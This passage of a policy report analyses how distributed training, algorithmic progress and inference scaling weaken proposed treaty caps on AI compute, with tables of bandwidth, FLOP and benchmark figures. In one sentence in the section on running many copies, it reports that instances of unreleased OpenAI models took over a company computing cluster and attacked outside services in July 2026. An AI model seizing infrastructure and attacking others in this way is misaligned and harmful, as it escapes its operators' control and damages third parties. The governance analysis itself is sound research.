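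### Quality and bandwidth

Douillard and colleagues trained models of three sizes with both methods, using eight groups for Decoupled DiLoCo. The table gives average percentage scores on seven text and seven image benchmarks.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: ordinary | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
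| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores were practically equal, while the image scores were slightly lower. In a longer test, with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, both differences were within 0.3 points. That run was the largest of these side-by-side comparisons and used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A frontier run uses more than 10,000 times as much, so the results don't prove that quality would hold up at the scale most proposed caps address.

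The saving in bandwidth is much clearer. Douillard and colleagues simulated how fast the links between data centres would have to be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. These figures are for the 5-billion-weight model, with one second of computation per step:

| Method | Two data centres | Eight data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 113 Gbit/s | 198 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit messages | 1.9 Gbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s |
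| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit messages | 0.49 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |

With 16-bit messages, the required bandwidth falls by a factor of about 60. The system sends one of 24 fragments at each step, or roughly 3.3 gigabits, and allows two steps for delivery. That comes to about 1.7 gigabits per second, close to the simulated figure for two data centres. In a separate test, shortening the messages to 4 bits raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%, but shortening them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

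Google also tested the method over real distances by training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that existing internet connections between data centres can supply this bandwidth. The run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The paper itself calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large ordinary run would have arranged faster links in advance.

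### Large companies can also lay fibre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs spread across a large company's own data centres from runs on computers that a community pools over the internet. Large companies may not need methods that reduce communication between sites, because they can afford fast links. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-weight model Nemotron-4 across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with some 1,500 chips in each. Together, the two sites ran at more than 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips.

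Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a far larger hypothetical case, with 23 sites in the eastern United States, a combined 10 gigawatts of power and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Together, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is a hundred times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which was then the largest known run.

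At that scale, the chips would need about five seconds to process each batch of data. Each exchange of updates between sites would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds for the signal to cross the network. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, training would take at most 5% longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

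Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because they are simpler to run. It expects companies to spread out above 10 gigawatts, mainly because no single location can easily supply that much electricity. Epoch AI earlier forecast that the largest distributed training run possible in the United States by 2030 would use between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

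### How far internet training has come

Training runs over the internet are much smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (March 2026) describe what they call the largest such pretraining run to date, by both model size and computation. Each group trained alone for 30 steps at a time, then sent only its largest changes, compressed, and kept the rest for later rounds. This cut each message to less than 1/146 of its full size. The table's sizes for internet runs are estimates, calculated as 6 × weights × tokens. Its figure for Grok 4 follows from Epoch AI's comparison.

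| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (not trained over the internet) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap between Covenant-72B and the frontier training runs of late 2026 is probably wider.

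More computation did not guarantee a better model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, Consilience scored 24.2% and INTELLECT-1 32.7%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the slow links.

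Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because a slightly outdated copy of the model can generate the attempts at a task. In the INTELLECT-2 project, hundreds of separate computers generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. Generating these attempts used four times as much computation as the training itself.

Model quality falls as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites earlier experiments in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every doubling of the number of groups has the same proportional effect, each doubling adds about 14% to the computation needed for a given result. A hundred groups would then need 2.5 times as much computation as a single cluster, and 10,000 groups six times as much. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. Google's more recent results with eight groups suggest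 a smaller penalty, although its 2-billion-weight model scored about four points lower on the image benchmarks with sixteen groups than with eight.

Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will limit training over the internet soon and expects the shortage of chips to matter more. The largest active network it found trained at about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. To judge how large such networks could become, Epoch AI looked at two networks built for other purposes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The money invested in Bitcoin's hardware would buy enough AI chips for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

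Since 2020 the largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If they continued at that rate from Covenant-72B, they would reach the proposed run caps quickly:

| Run cap | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Time to reach it from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 3 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 21 | 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 210 | 1.8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,100 | 2.6 years |

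Epoch AI thinks the growth could last three to six years but does not expect these networks to catch up with the frontier this decade. But for an agreement, how close they are to the cap matters more than how close they are to the frontier. Internet training poses little threat to a cap of 10^27 FLOP now, but it is already a practical concern under the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### A cluster cap loses most of its force

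Suppose a treaty limits each site to 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, one site would need more than nine months for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A developer that linked eight such sites would need about 55 days if the loss of efficiency meant using 1.5 times as much computation, and 37 days if there were no loss. The cap would still make training more expensive, but the size of model a developer could train would depend on how many sites it could afford, so states with many chips would lose the least.

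A cap could instead count sites joined by fast links as one cluster. This would cover Epoch AI's hypothetical network, in which neighbouring sites exchange 6 million gigabits per second over fibre that inspectors could look for. The rule would be far less useful against Google's method, which needs only ordinary connections between data centres.

Inspectors could also limit each site's connection to the outside, as Scher and Thiergart propose, but they would need to set the limit much lower than ordinary training requires. They have some room to do so, because a site that sent its users a million words of text a second would need only about 50 megabits per second, a tenth of the lowest figure in the bandwidth table. Such a limit would be harder on sites that handled video or large scientific datasets, and further advances in compression would narrow the gap between the bandwidth needed for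 training and the bandwidth needed to send users text.

The remaining option is to count all chips that work on the same model, however slow their links. The cap would then formally cover training spread across many sites, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing. A cluster cap would lose its main advantage over a run cap, which is that inspectors can check it without looking at anyone's work.

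### The memory limit in the treaty draft

The 16-H100 monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar weakness. One of the draft's tests for a networked group is whether its links carry more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose that figure because links between AI servers are faster and almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower. Developers generally considered such internet connections too slow for training.

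MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged that small separate sites could be misused to train a forbidden model. The draft's legal definition already covered joint training over slow links, but inspectors would not routinely monitor groups below the threshold.

MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition. Owners would now have to register a group if either its computing power or its memory exceeded that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The memory limit helps because each group in DiLoCo has to hold its own copy of the model, and a limit on computing power alone does not restrict how large that copy can be.

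The change followed a review of published experiments and a simulation of larger networks. MIRI concluded that the memory limit would make a secret network considerably more expensive and easier to detect. It also relies on an early search for existing chips, protection for whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the simulation extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried. The new rule would also require some law-abiding owners to register because their chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed.

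### Holdings caps and run caps still apply

Spreading a run across sites doesn't change how many chips a state holds, so a holdings cap still applies. Ten sites with 100,000 H100s each use up the same allowance as one site with a million. But low-communication training makes it riskier for inspectors to ignore scattered chips on the assumption that they can't be used together.

Old chips also stay useful for longer. Douillard and colleagues used Decoupled DiLoCo to train one model on two types of Google chip, in groups that ran at different speeds. The faster chips did not have to wait for the slower ones, as they would in ordinary training, and the model scored about as well as one whose groups all waited for each other. Inspectors enforcing a cap on chip holdings would therefore have to keep counting old chips until their owners proved they had destroyed them.

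A **run cap** forbids an oversized run wherever the chips are. It also puts distributed training at a disadvantage, because wasted computation counts toward the cap. If training in eight groups wastes a third of the computation, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP gets a model only as good as one trained with about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP without that waste. Under a cluster cap, the same waste adds expense and time but doesn't count toward the limit.

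However, checking the run is harder. Each cloud company has records of only its own customers, so none would see the whole of a run that used several providers. Ansari also notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when providers share the work.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for a distributed run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, and participants came and went while a blockchain-based system scored their contributions. A treaty would have to specify whether the organisers, the participants or the companies hosting the hardware must declare such a run. Inspectors could easily have noticed the Covenant-72B run, though, because the organisers recruited openly and the participants could see where everyone's updates were stored.

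Some of the checks on records would still work. Shavit's method samples registered chips wherever they are, so a large run would still leave evidence on many of them. Re-running part of the training is harder with Decoupled DiLoCo, because the result depends on which updates arrived in time. Google's engineers needed to repeat runs exactly for their own tests, so they built a log, or "event tape", of the order of messages, the amount of data each group had processed and every breakdown. The log lets them reproduce the training bit for bit. A treaty could require developers to keep one for any run that spans several sites, although inspectors would still need the training data, saved copies of the model and a way to detect a forged log.

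## How quickly do fixed limits lose their effect?

Low-communication training mainly weakens cluster caps. Better algorithms weaken every cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

> computation needed after t years = starting amount ÷ g^t

The table applies this to a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run. The middle columns show how much computation a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last two show the effective compute of a run at the cap, which is the computation that would be needed to get the same result with today's methods.

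| Years | Needed, g = 3 | Needed, g = 10 | Effective compute at the cap, g = 3 | Effective compute at the cap, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 10^30 |

At g = 3, a developer who obeyed the cap would need a little over four years to match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. At g = 10, the developer would need two years.

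Fixed limits could keep losing their effect for a long time. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that better software could eventually make computing about a trillion times more productive. It also estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is also MIRI's proposed cap. By that estimate, if training ever became as efficient as the brain, a run within the cap could produce a system that had learned as much as a person.

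### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers estimate g by comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same performance. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From how the 2025 methods improve with more computation, it calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

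Some methods help more in larger runs, so part of that gain comes from the growth of the run. If the company tried its 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. This version of the calculation suits a treaty better because a run cap would stop runs from growing.

Older estimates mostly agreed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The best-known estimate covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, lists three estimates in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months.

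Newer estimates disagree far more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. A line fitted to these models showed that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds that the computation needed falls about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the computation needed 12-fold and the newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent,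 so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

| Measure | Fall each year | Time until a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Small models, public methods and data | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1–1.7 years |

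Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. But it calls the existing estimates incredibly uncertain because they rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2026 conference paper, compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The advantage of transformers grew with the size of the run. The paper accounts for a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, close to 90% of that gain came from methods whose advantage also grows with size, and the rest amounts to only about 2.4-fold.

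A low run cap might therefore last longer than the industry's past record suggests, because it would keep training runs at sizes where many new methods help less. MIRI's catch-up figures suggest the opposite, and they are more relevant to a treaty because they measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. Some of the reduction in compute may come from training on a stronger model's outputs, which Aguirre's counting rule would add to the smaller model's total. Until someone separates these effects, negotiators could not safely assume that g is as low as three.

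### The acceleration of 2026

The formula also assumes that g stays constant. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' perplexity before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These rates don't give a value for g, because larger runs also reduce perplexity.

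gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

If gw is right, something similar could happen at the end of a run cap. Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could use in a large run, and developers would apply them all when the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and warn that the unused methods could leak, or let a company that broke the rules catch up quickly. They still think a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and governments could reduce the burst by lifting the limit gradually.

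The data are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that the scores may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity scores, so the measure did not reflect most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

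Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and it too traced the change to models trained to reason. A treaty cap based only on pretraining trends would not have accounted for this acceleration.

### Chips, watts or FLOP/s?

Faster chips also weaken a hardware cap that counts chips or watts, but not one that counts FLOP/s. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives an example. A limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips or 5 of the newer H100s. A limit of 16 chips would let the owner replace every A100 with an H100 and triple the computing power.

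| Unit of the cap | Do faster chips erode it? | Recent hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | About 21% more computing power per chip in one quarter |
| Watts | Yes | About 27% more per megawatt at a site with newer chips |
| Money | Yes | About 30% more per dollar each year |
| FLOP/s | No | None that counts |

The first row follows from Epoch AI's figures for Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The quarter included a switch to a more powerful chip, so the 21% rise in computing power per chip would not continue at that rate. The second row compares the Stargate site in Abilene with CoreWeave's data centres. The third row is a long-run trend that Barnett cites.

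At 30% a year, hardware would improve 3.7-fold in five years. Algorithms improving threefold a year would make the same hardware 243 times as productive in that time. Defining the limit in FLOP/s is still worthwhile, because it keeps better hardware from weakening the limit and has almost no drawbacks, but it doesn't address algorithmic progress, which is the larger problem.

A cap in watts is practical because inspectors can measure power from outside the building. It would suit an agreement meant to last a few years, but it would weaken as chips improve. Forethought cites an estimate that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient without a fundamentally new technology, so a gigawatt limit like Wenger's could eventually permit about 200 times as much computing.

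### Does a shortage of chips slow research?

Supporters of a holdings cap can argue that it slows the research that would weaken it. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a state with fewer chips should make fewer discoveries, whereas a cap on training runs leaves small experiments unrestricted.

Barnett tested a version of this claim by listing 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, then estimating how much computation the paper that introduced each one used. A limit of eight H100s per researcher or company would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could complete in 28 hours.

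The two kinds of limit would have blocked different research. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, took negligible computation to develop, but testing it required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit of eight chips would have stopped that work, while a limit on FLOP would have allowed it.

A national cap would be much looser than Barnett's limits. A state allowed 500,000 H100s could run more than 60,000 experiments on eight chips each at the same time. The cap would mainly constrain large experiments, which are becoming more common. The hardware used to develop the innovations in Barnett's list grew about 2.1-fold a year, and the computation about 2.5-fold. If those trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. The same state could still run 500 such projects at once if it used all its chips for them.

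Barnett's figures err in both directions. He counted published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later full-scale tests. But researchers short of chips would probably use them more carefully. He concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not be enough to stop that progress.

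Small experiments continue to produce improvements. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Entrants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. But a method that helps only in very large runs can look useless on eight chips. A cap on training runs would hold back some research too, because nobody could legally test such a method at full size.

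The argument for a holdings cap becomes stronger if AI systems do the research, since they need chips to think as well as to experiment. But Davidson describes models in which a fixed stock of chips would not prevent rapid acceleration. They depend on a ratio:

> r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is high enough (above one in the simplest version), each improvement produces AI researchers good enough to find the next one faster, and progress speeds up even with no new hardware. If r is too low, ideas become harder to find and progress slows. Estimates of r are based on past gains, which came partly from larger training runs, so they are probably too high for a world with fixed hardware. Davidson expects the overestimate to be small.

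Current evidence doesn't settle whether chips or ideas are the main constraint. METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them about two to four times as productive, but urges caution about both figures. The think tank IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests did. If progress hasn't sped up to match the reported productivity gains, the reason could be a shortage of chips for experiments or exaggerated self-reports.

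### Keeping a limit up to date

The simplest solution is to divide the cap by a fixed factor each year, but the parties would have to agree on that factor in advance. If they chose 3 and the correct factor was 10, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. If they chose 10 and the correct factor was 1.6, the cap would be about 240 times too low after the same period and would forbid much harmless work.

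Lowering a holdings cap can require states to give up hardware, while lowering a run cap doesn't. If a holdings cap of 10 million H100-equivalents fell threefold a year, it would reach 1.1 million after two years, and a state at the limit would have to destroy or seal almost nine-tenths of its chips. States might accept the initial cap and then refuse the lower ones.

Falling thresholds also make enforcement harder. Today a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 80,000 H100s running for a year. Two years from now, at g = 3, an equally capable model would need about 8,900, which would fit in a site slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fell, the search for hidden chips would fail first, while monitoring registered sites and tracing new chips would keep working at a higher cost. Chips that a state left out of its opening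 declaration would become more dangerous every year, even if the state acquired no more. Small users would also come under the rules. If MIRI's monitoring threshold fell to a ninth of its present level, a single H100 would reach it in about a month.

A technical body could instead reset the limits as evidence came in. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) called for this flexibility, and MIRI's draft allows changes to its thresholds. The body could use Davidson's calculation with runs of a fixed size, but companies would have to show it how well their newest methods worked. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. States would also have to let the body make binding decisions, because a state with a veto could keep an outdated cap in force.

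Capability tests would remove the need to estimate g because they measure the ability the parties care about. IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous research activities and encouraging companies that cross one to move computing to safety work or customers. Companies would have to give examiners access to unreleased models. If the test used perplexity, Larsen and colleagues think auditors might also need to read the training algorithms and datasets and try to draw out abilities that a company had hidden. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it would need other measures to offset its drawbacks.

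MIRI's objection that such tests come too late still applies, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that nobody can yet prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. Tests could help a technical body decide how far to lower the next cap, but replacing a cap with tests would be risky.

Research bans address the cause of the erosion. Under MIRI's plan, monitored runs could use only listed algorithms that predate the treaty, and inspectors would treat anything newer as evidence of illegal research. This check would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

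Such a ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, though they suspect better data matters less for large models. The ban would also be hard to define. Larsen and Dean, who need a similar definition for their cap on research computing, count any work that makes models more capable, even if its purpose is safety, and admit that many cases are borderline.

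To enforce a ban, governments would have to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, because others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and states that refuse to open military data centres would probably refuse to open classified laboratories. Interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

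## What dangers does a limit on training runs leave untouched?

Even a cap on training runs that kept pace with better algorithms would apply only to training. Once a model is trained, its owner can get more from it by adding hardware. The owner can let it reason longer about a problem, keep the best of many attempts, or run many copies at once. None of this changes the model's weights, so it doesn't count as training.

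### Longer reasoning on one problem

A model reasons by writing tokens that it then reads back, so longer reasoning takes more computation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much the extra computation helps by testing the same models with different token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

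The gain depends heavily on the subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 higher limits than testers normally allow:

| Test | Increase in token limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
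| TerminalBench (software tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off on these problems at smaller limits than most of the later models. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

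Cyberattacks are a good example. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no special skill. But more tokens don't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on a set of hacking challenges, yet hardly did better with a much higher limit.

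### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for n attempts:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if its attempts were independent. Real models gain less because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. The owner also has to recognise a success. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, whereas a chemist may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a recipe works. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' scores rose by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they were not.

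A model can sometimes make up for weak judgement by persisting. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models stopped solving new hacking challenges after about 50 requests, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more after 800.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at larger budgets each tenfold increase brought no more improvement than the one before. A state with ten times as many chips as its rival would therefore have a fairly modest advantage on any single problem, and would gain more by working on ten times as many problems.

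### Half a million copies

Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, as in the prediction step of training, but many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Counting only these active weights, the number of copies that a group of chips can run is roughly:

> copies = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak ÷ (2 × active weights × tokens per second for each copy)

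Take a model with 100 billion active weights, which needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose its owner has 50,000 H100s, which run at 10% of their peak 16-bit speed:

> 50,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.1 ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s
>
> 5 × 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 25 million tokens a second

That is enough to run half a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. About ten copies can share each chip because they all use the same stored weights. The 10% and the 50 tokens a second are illustrative assumptions. The calculation also leaves out the memory each copy needs for the text it is working on, so fewer copies could run on long tasks.

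The result rises and falls in proportion to the hardware:

| H100s | Copies |
|---|---|
| 16 | 160 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 5 million |
| 10 million | 100 million |

If the chips ran at 40% of peak, 50,000 of them could run 2 million copies of the model. If the model had a trillion active weights, they could run only 50,000 copies. These figures are consistent with Amodei's estimate, cited in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it.

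A run cap limits none of these numbers. At 40% of peak, the 50,000 chips in the example would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, and could then run the finished model for years.

Copies of a model can also work together. According to IFP, instances of unreleased OpenAI models did so in July 2026, when they took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

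The three uses compete for the same chips. As Ord points out, if a model needs 100 times as much computation for each task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies. A government with limited hardware would have to choose between a few copies that reason at length and many that do not.

### Can inference replace a forbidden training run?

*The Inference Gap* warns of a "threshold decoupling gap", in which developers train a model below a legal threshold and then use heavy inference to raise its performance to frontier level. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Few users could afford that much inference for every task, but a government might pay for it on a handful of important ones.

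In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used published scores to test whether more inference can make up for less training. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. He estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score, although those two token counts differ only 14-fold.

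Using more tokens on a task also only partly makes up for less training. In his data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every token budget, with the largest difference on hard tasks. When he compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the one with nine times as much training gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming.

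A cap on training runs therefore still limits the best results anyone can get, but heavy inference can partly make up for less training. If heavy inference is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, negotiators who want to rule out the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model would have to set the cap near 10^25 FLOP. They would also have to review that margin, because the number of tokens that models can use productively has been growing on most of the tests examined.

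Inference can also feed back into training. A developer could have a model reason at length, train it to give the same answers immediately, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and within 72 hours was beating an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Ord says it is not at all clear whether the method would work for language models. A limit on training runs could restrict it if every round counted toward the total.

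### Models whose weights are already public

Anyone can download and copy an open-weight model, so no treaty can recall it. Such models are not far behind the best closed ones:

| Ability | Lag of open models behind closed ones | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | AISI, July 2026 |
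| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 |

The last row shows GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

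MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If open-weight models continued to trail the best closed models by about half a year, the abilities of today's best closed models would be publicly available before then. An agreement could ban new releases of weights, but the ban would not cover weights released before states adopted it.

Most of the proposed run caps would not have prevented these releases. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Of the four proposed run caps, only Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited it.

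The three caps would affect an existing public model in different ways:

| Cap | Effect on further training | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap | Can forbid large amounts | None |
| Cluster cap | Slows it at any one site | Very little, since copies can run at separate sites |
| Holdings cap | Slows it by limiting total hardware | Limits how many the state can run at once |

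The post-training limit that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict how much anyone could improve an old model, but not how many people used it or what they used it for.

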